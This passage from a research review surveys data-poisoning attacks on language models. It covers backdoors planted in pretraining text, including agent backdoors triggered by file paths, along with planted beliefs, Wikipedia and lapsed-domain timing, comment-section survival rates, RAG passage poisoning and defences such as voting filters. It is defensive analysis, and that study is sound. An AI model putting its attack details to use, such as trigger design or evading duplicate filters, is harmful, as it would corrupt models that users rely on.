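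Most of the planted documents that worked stated the rule in ordinary prose, for instance in a programmer's note about a routine repair. Documents that imitated chats, as in Zhang's experiment, worked much less well. The researchers suggest that prose teaches the model a supposed fact that it can apply in new settings, while a habit of replying in a certain way may be easily overwritten by later training. Such prose can also be harder to filter out because it resembles legitimate technical writing.

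The attack's success depended heavily on the trigger. One trigger was a rare string that the attacker must somehow get the agent to read. The other was any file path containing "anthropic", which a user at that company might type during normal work. After all the clean training, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with the file path and 10.5% of prompts with the rare string. For the smallest agent, the figures were 13.1% and 2.1%. Models trained without planted documents never produced the command.

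Those rates come from runs with many planted documents. When the researchers cut the number to 2,500, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, again counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. The exact figure means little, because it comes from a single run and another run with twenty times as many planted tokens scored 0.8%. But 2,500 documents is ten times the 250 that reliably produced gibberish, so a backdoor that makes an agent act and survives full training probably needs far more than 250, at least in small models with a rare trigger. All these runs used the same amount of data, so they don't show whether the number of planted documents or their percentage of the data matters for this kind of backdoor.

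*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions, for similar reasons, that the gibberish result does not prove that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data. Anthropic limited its claim to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Repeated runs at four model sizes, supported by several fine-tuning experiments, are strong evidence that a small, nearly fixed number of documents can create such a backdoor, but the evidence that so few could create a lasting, harmful one is weak.

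Larger models may be more vulnerable, since attacks succeeded more often as model size increased in every configuration of the agent experiment. But the experiment tested only three sizes, up to 4 billion parameters, which is limited evidence about how models hundreds of times larger would behave. Some developers add a stage of training on high-quality data between pretraining and fine-tuning, and its effect on planted behaviour is unknown.

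### A general loss of quality

The percentage matters again when the attacker wants to make the whole model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether part of the training data was corrupted. They then measured how much higher the poisoned model's perplexity was on clean text. The relative increase, Δ, approximately followed a power law in the poisoned share ε:

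Δ ≈ Cε<sup>a</sup>

The exponent a determines how quickly the damage fades as the poisoned share shrinks. Halder and colleagues prove that under standard assumptions it should be 2, so reducing the share to a tenth would reduce the damage to a hundredth. A small poisoned share moves the model's parameters by an amount proportional to ε. Training on clean data has already brought the parameters to a smooth minimum of the loss, the quantity that training minimizes, and near that minimum a small step of size ε raises the loss by only about ε².

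The measured exponents were not whole numbers, and they drifted with model size and training time. To explain this, the researchers built a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. Ignoring these examples loses some of that information, but learning from them gives poisoned examples more influence. The best balance between the two produces a fractional exponent. In one version, where the parameter for extreme examples is 3, the exponent is 0.6 when the number of quantities to learn grows in step with the data, and about 1.33 when data are plentiful. With an exponent of 0.6, cutting the poison to a tenth still leaves about a quarter of the damage. The researchers present the link to real language models as a hypothesis.

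For any positive exponent, the damage shrinks as the poisoned share shrinks. A few hundred documents among hundreds of billions of tokens should therefore barely affect overall quality, which agrees with the backdoor experiments. Zhang and colleagues could not distinguish their gibberish-poisoned models from clean ones when the trigger was absent. Much of the apparent conflict between counts and percentages disappears once the attacker's goal is specified. The evidence on quality is more limited, though, because it comes from one set of training runs and a theory built to explain them. A more direct test would keep the number of corrupted documents fixed and add clean text, as Souly's team did for backdoors.

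### Changed beliefs and medical misinformation

A planted belief needs no trigger, so it can affect anyone who asks about the subject. Zhang and colleagues chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons. For the factual comparisons, they always planted the wrong answer, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest. They wrote 50 questions about each pair, planted answers to 40 and kept 10 for testing. After safety training, the poisoned models favoured the planted answer more often than the clean models did.

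This is moderate evidence that planted text can shift a model's preferences. The researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to two prepared answers, and a shift in those probabilities might not change what a chatbot writes. The dose was also large, at 100 million tokens for 100 comparisons, or about a million each if divided evenly. The researchers tried smaller doses only for gibberish. The shift may fade in larger models, as Graf and colleagues found that instruction tuning removed most of it in theirs. Neither result suggests that 250 documents could change a belief about a well-covered subject.

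Data poisoning is more worrying in medicine, because a false answer can injure someone. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack by planting false medical information in The Pile, a popular collection of training text. They targeted some medical concepts and used others as controls. Even a small amount of misinformation could produce a harmful model, according to a summary by AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety. The simulation did not measure harm to patients.

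Alber and colleagues also tested a way to catch false answers using a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between items, such as a drug and the disease it treats. Their algorithm compares a model's output with these fixed links. It checks the statement itself rather than the contributor's identity, so it can catch false statements that come from planted documents or from the model's own errors. The algorithm doesn't change the model, so every answer has to go through the check.

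The method also depends on an accurate, up-to-date graph. A correct answer based on a new discovery might fail the check because nobody has added the link yet, and an attacker who could edit the graph might get a false answer approved. Experts can write down many medical relationships in advance, but no comparable database could show which of two printers is better, so this kind of check would do little against a planted product preference.

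## Measurements of how much planted text survives into training data

Most of the pretraining experiments above skipped the steps that an outsider's text has to get through. A crawler must fetch the page, the developer's software must extract the text, and the text must pass the filters. Early work on this problem concentrated on the first step, placing false content where developers were sure to download it.

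### Lapsed domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Publishers of large image datasets often distribute only web addresses and captions, because storing the pictures would be expensive and sharing them might break copyright law. Users may download the images years later, when some of the listed domains have lapsed and are for sale.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how many images an attacker could replace by buying lapsed domains. These domains hosted 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M, a 2021 list of 408 million images, and 6.48% of those in PubFig, a 2010 list of celebrity photographs. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. COYO-700M, which took nearly a year to compile, was already exposed on the day it was released, when $1,000 would have bought the domains hosting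 0.1% of its images.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six lapsed domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, without serving any pictures. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. In a separate test on their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images for each of ten targets, or 0.00025% of the dataset per target, and trained a model on the result. The model gave the researchers' chosen label to six of the ten target pictures. The researchers also searched two datasets for domains that had new owners and now served different images, and found no evidence that anybody had carried out the attack.

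Wikipedia's volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic copies of the encyclopedia, and a false edit that is live when an article is copied stays in that copy permanently. English Wikipedia made its copies on fixed dates and went through the articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when a given article would be copied, usually to within about half an hour. They combined these predictions with records of how quickly editors had undone past vandalism and estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and most were higher than for English, largely because smaller encyclopedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict. The researchers made no edits, and their calculation ignores the blocks and rate limits that would probably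 stop anyone who tried to change so many articles.

Six of the image datasets now publish cryptographic hashes of their pictures, and the most popular download program has an option to check them. Carlini and colleagues suggested copying Wikipedia articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day and applying any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. In their data, a one-day window would have caught 90% of the vandalism that editors eventually undid, compared with 50% for a five-minute window. Random ordering would work less well against somebody with many accounts, who could restore the false text each time an editor removed it. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but the researchers do not report that it changed its procedure.

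### From a comment section to a training corpus

Neither attack covers the rest of the web. Graf and colleagues estimated how often text planted in comment sections there would end up in a finished corpus. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(the page takes outside text) × P(extraction keeps the text) × P(the page passes the filters)

Each probability applies only to pages that have passed the step before. For the first, the researchers used the share of crawled pages on which they had found comments, 3.4%. For the second, they replaced the comments in saved pages with question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words, then ran the program that Dolma 3's developers used to strip menus and other clutter from pages. For the third, they applied Dolma 3's filters, which check features such as length and repetition, then language, then a quality score. The last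 column shows how many of 100,000 crawled pages would remain after each step.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Extraction keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| The page passes the general rules | 28.8% | 704 |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

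The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them, and the whole chain gives 0.13%. (The paper's introduction says 0.15%.)

Dolma 3's filters accept or reject whole pages, so whether a planted comment survives depends mostly on the article above it. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, close to the 5.5% for pages with planted comments. Even a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia passed every filter. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, revise planted comments over several rounds using the filters' results as feedback, but this did not significantly improve survival.

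The researchers point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3, but the first percentage is a share of crawled pages before filtering and the second is a share of documents in the corpus. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents the corpus, reports that filtering and deduplication reduced 252.6 billion crawled documents to 9.7 billion. Since most ordinary pages are removed too, the planted share of what remains would be higher than 0.13%. But an attacker is unlikely to get anywhere near that figure, because reaching it would require a comment on every page that has a comment section. A monthly release of Common Crawl contains roughly two billion items, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, so 3.4% of it would be about 68 million pages.

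A more useful calculation is how many attempts an attacker needs for 250 documents, the number from the gibberish experiments, to survive. Dividing 250 by the probability of inclusion gives:

250 / 0.00134 ≈ 187,000 pages

Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to one million pages, which they consider feasible with automation. Nearly 97% of those pages have no comment section, so an attacker who skipped them would have to place only about 6,300 comments.

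However, 6,300 comments might not be enough to backdoor a model. The 250 documents in the earlier experiment contained about 1,700 tokens each, most of them gibberish, while these comments were each a few dozen words of ordinary English. Nobody has shown that 250 texts of that length would backdoor a model.

The 3.4% is also probably too high. A saved page doesn't show whether the site has a spam filter or a moderator who would have deleted the comment before the next crawl. Many sites also require an account to comment. In a larger sample from the same crawl, only 84,429 of the 372,883 pages with comment sections (23%) accepted comments from people without an account. On the other 77%, an attacker needs at least one account, and probably several if the site bans spammers. Identity checks could make this attack more expensive, but most of these sites have little reason to pay for anything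 stricter than an email address.

### Advertisements and rewritten text

Graf and colleagues found that automated advertising doesn't work as a way to plant text in Common Crawl, although anyone with a budget can buy space on thousands of sites at once. An advertising network fills its slots by running an auction when a visitor's browser loads the page, but Common Crawl saves the page as the server sends it and never runs its scripts. Among 1,056,481 advertising slots in the archive, 92.9% were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement.

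Some crawlers do run the scripts, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages in a real browser. About three quarters of the slots then filled with a frame from another site, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but all of it was either Google's suggested search topics or stray code. The test did not cover sponsored articles, which the site owner writes into the page. DFRLab found a similar contrast in Glassbridge, a group of websites that republish Chinese state media. Scripts load most of the articles on those sites, and the archived copies that DFRLab checked contained no article text. Paid press releases on the same domains did not depend on scripts, and Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, could complete one almost word for word.

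Some developers also have a language model rewrite crawled pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether planted text survives this step by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase pages in the style of Wikipedia, using between 257 and 310 pages for each kind of attack. Random characters meant to teach a model to write gibberish survived in 1.2% of pages. A trigger string attached to harmful questions survived in 6.7%, but the harmful answers survived in 70%. False claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

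The difference makes sense because a paraphrase is meant to change the wording of a text and keep its meaning. It can remove gibberish and trigger strings, which are only wording, but a competent paraphrase will keep a claim that Boeing makes better cargo planes than Airbus. Rewriting may therefore be a good defence against the simplest backdoors, but it would do far less against an attacker who wants to spread a false claim. The agent backdoors described earlier might also survive, since they worked best as rules stated in ordinary prose, but this test did not include them.

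### Planted pages that real crawlers collected

All the survival rates so far come from simulations. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) follows real pages planted by website owners who object to AI training and serve bad text to crawlers. Nepenthes, one of the tools these owners use, traps a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages that mostly make no sense. Another, Poison Fountain, returns readable documentation and computer code with deliberate errors.

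The researchers found eight public addresses where people said they were running such tools. Common Crawl had stored usable output from three of them, totaling 564 distinct documents in the first half of 2026. The tools' own developers ran all three, so these figures don't show how the tools perform on other people's websites. The researchers then searched part of FineWeb, a public training corpus built from Common Crawl, for pages from the Nepenthes maze. Common Crawl had captured 36 maze pages in the two crawls they searched, and one of these (2.8%) was in FineWeb. This is close to the 3.0% they got by running archived maze pages through their own copy of FineWeb's filters. One page is weak evidence, but it is the only direct evidence here that simulated filtering gives realistic figures.

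They also ran several kinds of text through copies of three public sets of filters. Survival varied enormously:

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain's false text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages, generated from web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary crawled pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Poison Fountain's text survived more often than ordinary pages under two of the three filter sets, partly because only 28.1% of the ordinary pages were in English. More importantly for HALFLIFE, the same false text was about 500 times as likely to survive C4's filters as DCLM-baseline's. The 5.5% that Graf and colleagues measured with Dolma 3's filters could therefore be very different with another developer's filters.

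When the filters removed false text, they did so because of its form. Most of the Poison Fountain text they removed broke a rule that most words in a document must contain a letter. Genuine technical documentation breaks this rule even more often. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues rebuilt another maze's page layout and filled it with generated text, 91.9% of the pages passed FineWeb's filters. Without the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs, only 16.4% passed.

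The results for code were even worse for developers. Three annotators examined a sample of Poison Fountain's code by hand and found errors in 66.5% of it. The filters for StarCoder2, a model that writes code, accepted 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Of the hand-checked samples that the filters accepted, 65.2% contained errors. Poison Fountain's code would reach these filters only if somebody uploaded it to a public repository, because StarCoder2's developers collected their data there and not from web pages.

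Some developers are loosening their filtering rules, rather than tightening them, to keep good technical text. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a standard set of such rules would have discarded 80–88% of the tokens in its web collections on science, code and mathematics, so the model's developers filtered each subject separately. They obtained pages from other providers as well as Common Crawl, so an audit of Common Crawl alone would miss any planted text that came in through those providers.

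Counting archived pages can also exaggerate how much planted text reaches models, because an archived page may never be used in training. DFRLab found that the number of archived articles from the English-language site of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, rose from 37 to about 40,000 in the year to November 2025. To look for signs that a model had trained on propaganda, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentences of known propaganda articles. The model completed one article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, almost word for word. It failed to reproduce anything from another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages.

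A near-exact completion is good evidence that the model trained on the article, but a failure is weak evidence that it did not, since models memorize only a small part of their training data. The test couldn't cover most of Pravda's output, which appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023. DFRLab's conclusion that Russian propaganda has already reached a model's training data seems right for RT, but for Pravda, DFRLab has shown only that the pages are in the archive.

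### What surviving comments do to a model

Graf and colleagues also trained models to test whether comments that got through would affect them. They used five model sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and three pairs of rival companies: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 questions with answers favouring one company, planted 40 and kept 20 for testing. They scored each model by how often it gave a higher probability to the answer favouring that company than to the same answer with the names swapped. Models trained on clean data scored between 51% and 57%.

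The next table shows how many points higher the poisoned models scored when planted text made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens. The last column gives the difference after instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning on example conversations. The conversations used here contained no planted text.

| Parameters | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
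| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Before tuning, the attack worked about equally well at every model size. After tuning, about 40% of the shift remained in the smallest model and about 14% in the largest. The 2.6 points left in the largest model may be partly noise. That is fewer than two answers out of 60 (20 test questions for each of three pairs), and planting a tenth as much text left a slightly larger shift of 3.3 points. When the researchers removed the labels that marked the planted text as a dialogue, the shift in the largest model disappeared after tuning.

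These results suggest that planted comments would have little effect on a finished chatbot's preference between two well-known companies. Commercial models are much larger than the models tested, and developers put them through more than one round of further training. Someone who downloads a model that has only been pretrained would get the full shift, and whether it faded would depend on how they trained the model further.

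The doses were also large. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so a 0.1% dose is 52 million tokens about a single pair of companies. At roughly 50 tokens per comment, that is about a million comments, and an attacker would have to place about 26 million for that many to survive. The lowest dose, 0.001%, still shifted the largest model by 11.2 points before tuning. An attacker would have to place about 260,000 comments to reach that dose, of which about 10,000 would survive.

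But Zhang and colleagues, in the 2024 experiments described earlier, found that product preferences did survive safety training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Dose can't explain the disagreement, because the planted text for each comparison made up only about 0.001% of the training tokens. The two teams used different fine-tuning data, and Zhang's planted text always imitated chats, which may explain some of the disagreement. Until somebody tests both methods on the same model, it is hard to say how much of a planted preference a typical chatbot would keep. The results don't apply to backdoors.

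### Proposed remedies

Graf and colleagues propose three changes to how developers process web pages, none of which they tested:

- Extraction software could separate comments from the article, then either delete them or filter them more strictly.
- Developers could give less weight to pages that let people post without an account.
- They could compare copies of the same page from successive crawls and treat pages with newly added comments as riskier.

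Separating the comments from the article seems the most promising, because it would stop a planted comment from getting through just because the article is good. The drawback is that some useful discussion would be lost, such as a reader's correction or a bug fix. Giving a page less weight penalizes the article for having a comment form. Comparing copies would flag every page where people are still commenting, and the developer would then need a way to tell honest new comments from planted ones.

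The researchers also suggest that site owners require accounts, limit how fast people can post and remove repetitive comments. Because 85% of the pages with comment sections run on WordPress, a change to its default settings could reach many of them at once.

Carlini and colleagues also raised the possibility of trusting content in general web data only if it appears on many different websites. An attacker who buys lapsed domains would then have to buy many more of them. This would be a poor defence against comments, since one person can post the same claim on many sites.

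## Experiments that plant passages in retrieval systems

A false claim can also reach a chatbot's answers without entering its training data, through the documents that a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system looks up. For this to happen, the search must return the planted passage for the attacker's chosen question, and the passage must lead the model to the attacker's answer.

### Five passages among millions

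Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, tested passages written only to be retrieved, passages written only to support a false answer, and passages written to do both. The retriever, the part of the system that searches, turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers called embeddings. It returns the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the question's, so a passage that merely repeats the question ranks high. In a test with Google's PaLM 2 model, five such passages took all five places in the search results, but they contained no answer, and the system gave the attacker's answer to only 3% of questions. Passages written only to support the false answer took about half of the places, and the system gave that answer to 69% of questions. When passages both repeated the question and supported the false answer, the figure was 97%.

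The full experiment used three public sets of questions, paired with collections of 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million passages. Zou and colleagues chose 100 questions from each set and a false answer to each, such as Tim Cook for the head of OpenAI. They planted five passages per question, without looking at the collection or querying the model. The attack produced the false answer for 88–99% of questions, depending on the collection and the model. The eight models were PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 and three sizes of Vicuna, an open chatbot model.

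Five passages among 2.7 million is about 0.0002% of the collection, but the planted passages filled 96% of the places in the search results, so the model received almost nothing else. The experiment is strong evidence that a few passages can dominate the results for a chosen question, but much weaker evidence of how a model responds to a mix of true and false passages. All eight models tested are also now old.

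Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, planted three passages per question in a system that returned five passages per search. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the attack succeeded on 57.6% of the questions for which the search returned at least one planted passage. In a further test, they kept the question and the genuine passages fixed and changed only the number of planted ones. The attacker's answer appeared 6.4% of the time with no planted passages, 48.4% with one, 54.3% with two and 57.8% with three.

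Most of the damage to this undefended model therefore came from the first passage. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a successor to *PoisonedRAG* that plants only one text per question. Limiting each author to a single passage would not be enough to protect a system with no other defence.

### Six passages that look like six sources

An attacker who plants several passages risks losing them to a filter that removes duplicates. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, examined how much protection such a filter gives. For each question, they had a language model write six passages of about 100 words each, all supporting the same false answer in different words. A reader could mistake these for six independent sources. For comparison, they made groups of six nearly identical copies.

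They first tried a filter that measures word overlap, which is the number of distinct words two passages share divided by the number of distinct words in the two together. With a threshold of 60%, it caught every group of copies and none of the varied groups. It missed the varied groups partly because Lee and Kim had already removed any with more overlap than that when they built their collection. But the varied passages were also well under the limit, with an average overlap of only 27% in this test. A filter strict enough to catch them might also remove many honest passages on the same subject.

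A filter can compare meanings instead, by measuring how similar the passages' embeddings are. This caught all the copies at every threshold. For the varied groups, Lee and Kim had to choose between missing attacks and flagging honest text:

| Similarity threshold | Varied groups caught | Honest same-topic pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.95 | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 0.2% |

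Two honest articles about the same event contain much the same information, so some false alarms are unavoidable. The middle row is a less reasonable compromise than it looks, because its false-alarm rate applies to each pair of passages and a search compares many pairs. Ten passages make 45 pairs. If all ten are honest passages on one topic, and each pair has an independent 1.8% chance of a false alarm, about 56% of searches will produce at least one. At 12.1%, nearly all of them will. Real pairs are not independent, so the true figures would differ, but the per-pair rate still understates how often a search produces a false alarm.

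### Wrong answers that the attacker didn't choose

The varied wording also changed the model's answers. To measure this without the luck of the search, Lee and Kim fixed the ten passages that the model received: six planted, two supporting the correct answer and two fillers. They call this forced exposure. They then sorted each answer into one of four outcomes. It could be correct, hijacked (the attacker's answer), an abstention such as "unknown", or drift, which is a wrong answer that the attacker did not choose. These are the results for 500 questions and one model, Qwen2.5-72B:

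| Outcome | Six copies | Six varied passages |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.4% | 19.2% |
| Hijacked | 4.0% | 22.8% |
| Abstention | 38.2% | 30.8% |
| Drift | 41.4% | 27.2% |

The attacker's answer appeared almost six times as often with varied passages as with copies of a single passage. Lee and Kim plausibly attribute this to the appearance of independent evidence, but passage quality may also account for some of the gap. If a copied passage supports the false answer badly, all six copies have the same fault, while a varied group may include a better passage. When Lee and Kim checked 100 varied groups by hand, only 76 fully met their standard for supporting the false answer. Repeating the test with copies of each group's most persuasive passage would help separate the two explanations.

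Attack success rate counts only the hijacked answers. The copies had a rate of only 4.0%, but the model answered even fewer questions correctly with them than with the varied passages. Copies would therefore work at least as well for an attacker who only wants to keep people from finding the right answer.

However, models also abstain or drift without an attack. Lee and Kim emphasize that these two outcomes made up 47–66% of answers when planted passages competed in an ordinary search, but the same five models abstained or drifted on 52–71% of questions with no attack. A fairer measure uses only the questions that a model had answered correctly from clean search results. Under forced exposure, Qwen2.5-72B still answered 30% of those correctly, gave the attacker's answer to 26%, abstained on 31% and drifted on 12%. Attack success rate therefore counts a little over a third of the correct answers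 that the model lost.

Two models with the same attack success rate can also fail in different ways. Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, both gave the attacker's answer about 21% of the time under forced exposure. Qwen abstained on 36.0% of questions and drifted on 23.8%, while GPT-OSS abstained on 19.5% and drifted on 41.0%. Part of GPT-OSS's drift is an artefact, because it ran out of space before finishing its answer on 14–23% of questions, and Lee and Kim scored those answers as drift. The difference still matters because users can look elsewhere after an abstention but may act on a wrong answer.

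In the ordinary search, about four of Lee and Kim's six planted passages reached the top ten. The five models then gave the attacker's answer to 15–22% of questions, far below the 88–99% in *PoisonedRAG*, where planted passages filled nearly all of the top five places. Lee and Kim also counted a response only if it exactly matched the attacker's answer, while Zou and colleagues counted any response that contained it. The models and questions differed too, so the gap doesn't show that newer models are safer.

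### Voting over passages

If a few of the returned passages may be false, one defence is to go with the majority. Partition voting does this in training by letting each record influence only one of many models. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to search results in a system called RobustRAG. The model answers separately from each passage or small group of passages, so a planted passage cannot affect the answers drawn from the others. One version then collects the keywords that appear in many of these answers, counting each keyword once per answer, and has the model write a final response from those keywords.

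In tests that mostly planted one passage among ten, RobustRAG reduced attack success from over 90% to about 10%. On a set of questions about recent news, it answered 71% correctly without an attack. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer whatever the planted passage contained. They state that the defense requires useful genuine passages to outnumber planted ones. Otherwise, they note, even a person relying on the same passages couldn't find the right answer.

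Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, replace the keyword count with a search for contradictions. The model again answers from each passage separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for conflict. The system keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't conflict, preferring the passages that the search engine ranked higher if two sets are the same size. The model then writes its final answer from that set. The table gives the share of questions that GPT-4o-mini answered correctly with ten passages, one of which carried a hidden instruction in the attacked cases:

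| Defence | No attack | Attack on top-ranked passage | Attack on lowest-ranked passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

Shen and colleagues report similar trends for planted false statements. Their defence's main advantage over RobustRAG is that it has almost no effect on performance when there is no attack. But the proof behind it applies only when the attacker controls at most a fifth of the passages. They also tested it with 40% of 50 passages under attack, and it was much more robust than RobustRAG. However, the attacked passages in that test were always the lowest-ranked, where this defence is strongest, whereas the planted passages in *PoisonedRAG* ranked at the top.

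Li and colleagues tested both defences with up to three planted passages among five. The questions had such short answers that both methods reduced to the same vote, so the results don't cover everything either system can do. The vote still produced the attacker's answer on 22.8% of questions with one planted passage, 51.9% with two and 59.1% with three. Overall, voting lowered attack success only from 57.6% to 51.2%, and it reduced accuracy without an attack from 32.8% to 21.6%.

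Two planted passages out of five won about half the time, even though they were a minority. The other three may be off the subject or disagree with one another, which leaves the two planted passages as the largest group that agrees. *SMSR* (2026) describes a related problem in votes that compare the exact text of answers. Suppose seven honest runs of a model all amount to "I don't know" but phrase it in seven ways, and three runs give the same false figure. The false figure wins by three votes to one. In that paper's experiment, grouping answers by meaning cut the attack's success rate by a factor of about two and a half, to 37.8%.

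Counting passages more carefully doesn't help once one author has written most of them. A majority is informative because separate sources are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose five authors each write one passage, and each is independently right 80% of the time. The majority will be right about 94% of the time. If one of those authors instead writes three of the five passages, all with the same answer, the majority will always be that author's answer, which is right 80% of the time if the author is honest and never if the author is lying.

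Voting over passages is vulnerable to Douceur's Sybil problem, because one source can supply many passages just as one person can create many accounts. This can also happen by accident, as when several news sites rewrite the same mistaken press release. Allowing one vote per website would not prevent it, since one person can post on many sites. Voting therefore requires evidence beyond the text of who wrote each passage.

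Some defences make the problem worse by favouring passages that agree with each other. SeCon-RAG sorts passages into two clusters and keeps the more self-consistent one. In Li and colleagues' tests, it kept the attacker's cluster often enough that the attack succeeded on 40.7% of questions.

Their own filter, CoordGuard, does the reverse by removing tight clusters of passages that resemble both the question and one another. In its strictest mode, it lowered attack success to 16.7%, but it also lowered accuracy without an attack from 32.8% to 19.2% and removed passages from 90% of searches that were not under attack. Most of the lost accuracy came from questions where the only passages supporting the right answer formed a tight cluster themselves. A milder mode kept accuracy at 31.5% but let the attack succeed on 33.1% of questions.

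Lee and Kim's four outcomes are also useful here. Among the questions that the attack had hijacked, CoordGuard's strict mode restored the correct answer for only 21%, while 61% ended with a different wrong answer. If only attack success were reported, that 61% would count as successes for the defence.

The remaining approach at this stage is to stop planted passages from being retrieved, by testing how much a passage's rank depends on particular fragments of it. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) describes two such defences. They work against documents that need added text to rank well, but according to the paper they may fail when the false document is itself relevant to the question. They may therefore miss an ordinary-looking false article about the right subject.

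### Weighting sources by reliability

A system can also weight passages by the credibility of their source. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists RA-RAG as one defence that does this. If the weights are right, a single reliable site can outweigh several planted passages, so it matters less that one person wrote them all.

There is little evidence that penalizing less reliable types of source works. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested such a penalty on ten queries. The average share of planted documents among the results fell only from 0.32 to 0.28, and the results varied by topic. In some cases the penalty pushed down honest documents from low-rated sources and let planted ones move up. An attacker who could falsely label a document as coming from a reliable type of source could avoid the penalty entirely. Ten queries are too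 few to establish much about the size of the benefit, but the weakness to false labels follows from the design, because the penalty depends on correctly identifying where each document came from.

Reliability weighting has had a harder test in the stored memory of AI agents, which save records from one session and search them in later ones. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, added three false conversations for each of 120 questions to Aegis, a memory system that Karunanidhi's company develops. These 360 records were 1.2% of the total, and they cut correct answers from 85% to 30%. A screening step that was good at catching hidden instructions let in all 360 because they contained no instructions. Aegis also ranks records partly by how trustworthy their channel is, but the default weight made no measurable difference. A heavier weight raised accuracy to 47.5%, but in a separate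 test where the true records had arrived through an untrusted channel, it excluded all of them and left accuracy at 4.2%. A developer has little reason to exaggerate its own product's failures, and other work suggests that these are not limited to Aegis. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, ran 1,227 cases on ten models, including GPT-5, and the undefended agents did what the attacker wanted in 55–67% of cases, depending on the model. Checks on incoming records worked less well when the attacker split a falsehood among several records that each looked harmless. Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, found that all five memory systems they tested were susceptible, though the effects varied widely.

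Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many returned records may come from untrusted channels, instead of lowering those records' scores. The limit would keep some room for true records from unfamiliar sources, and a planted record couldn't get around it by matching the question more closely. Karunanidhi has not built it. A planted record could still take one of the places allowed to untrusted channels, and in Li and colleagues' experiment one place was often enough.

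### What laboratory collections leave out

Nearly all these experiments put the planted passages straight into a collection, or even into a shortlist of search results. Li and colleagues compared the two. Their main test added the planted passages to a shortlist of 50 that a first search had already produced. They also tried putting the passages into the full collection, which meant the passages had to get through the first search too. At least one of the three passages then reached the model for 76.6% of questions, down from 94.1%, and all three reached it for 19.9%, down from 52.9%. When at least one passage reached the model, the attack still succeeded about half the time. Its success rate across all targeted questions fell from roughly 54% to 39%.

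A web search engine is a tougher obstacle than either version because it can take into account who links to a page and how established the site is, and search companies have spent more than two decades fighting people who manipulate rankings. Shen and colleagues argue that this makes it hard for an attacker to hold many of the top places. The argument is reasonable, but they assume this difficulty in their experiments and do not measure it. Observations of live chatbots repeating planted web pages are better evidence.

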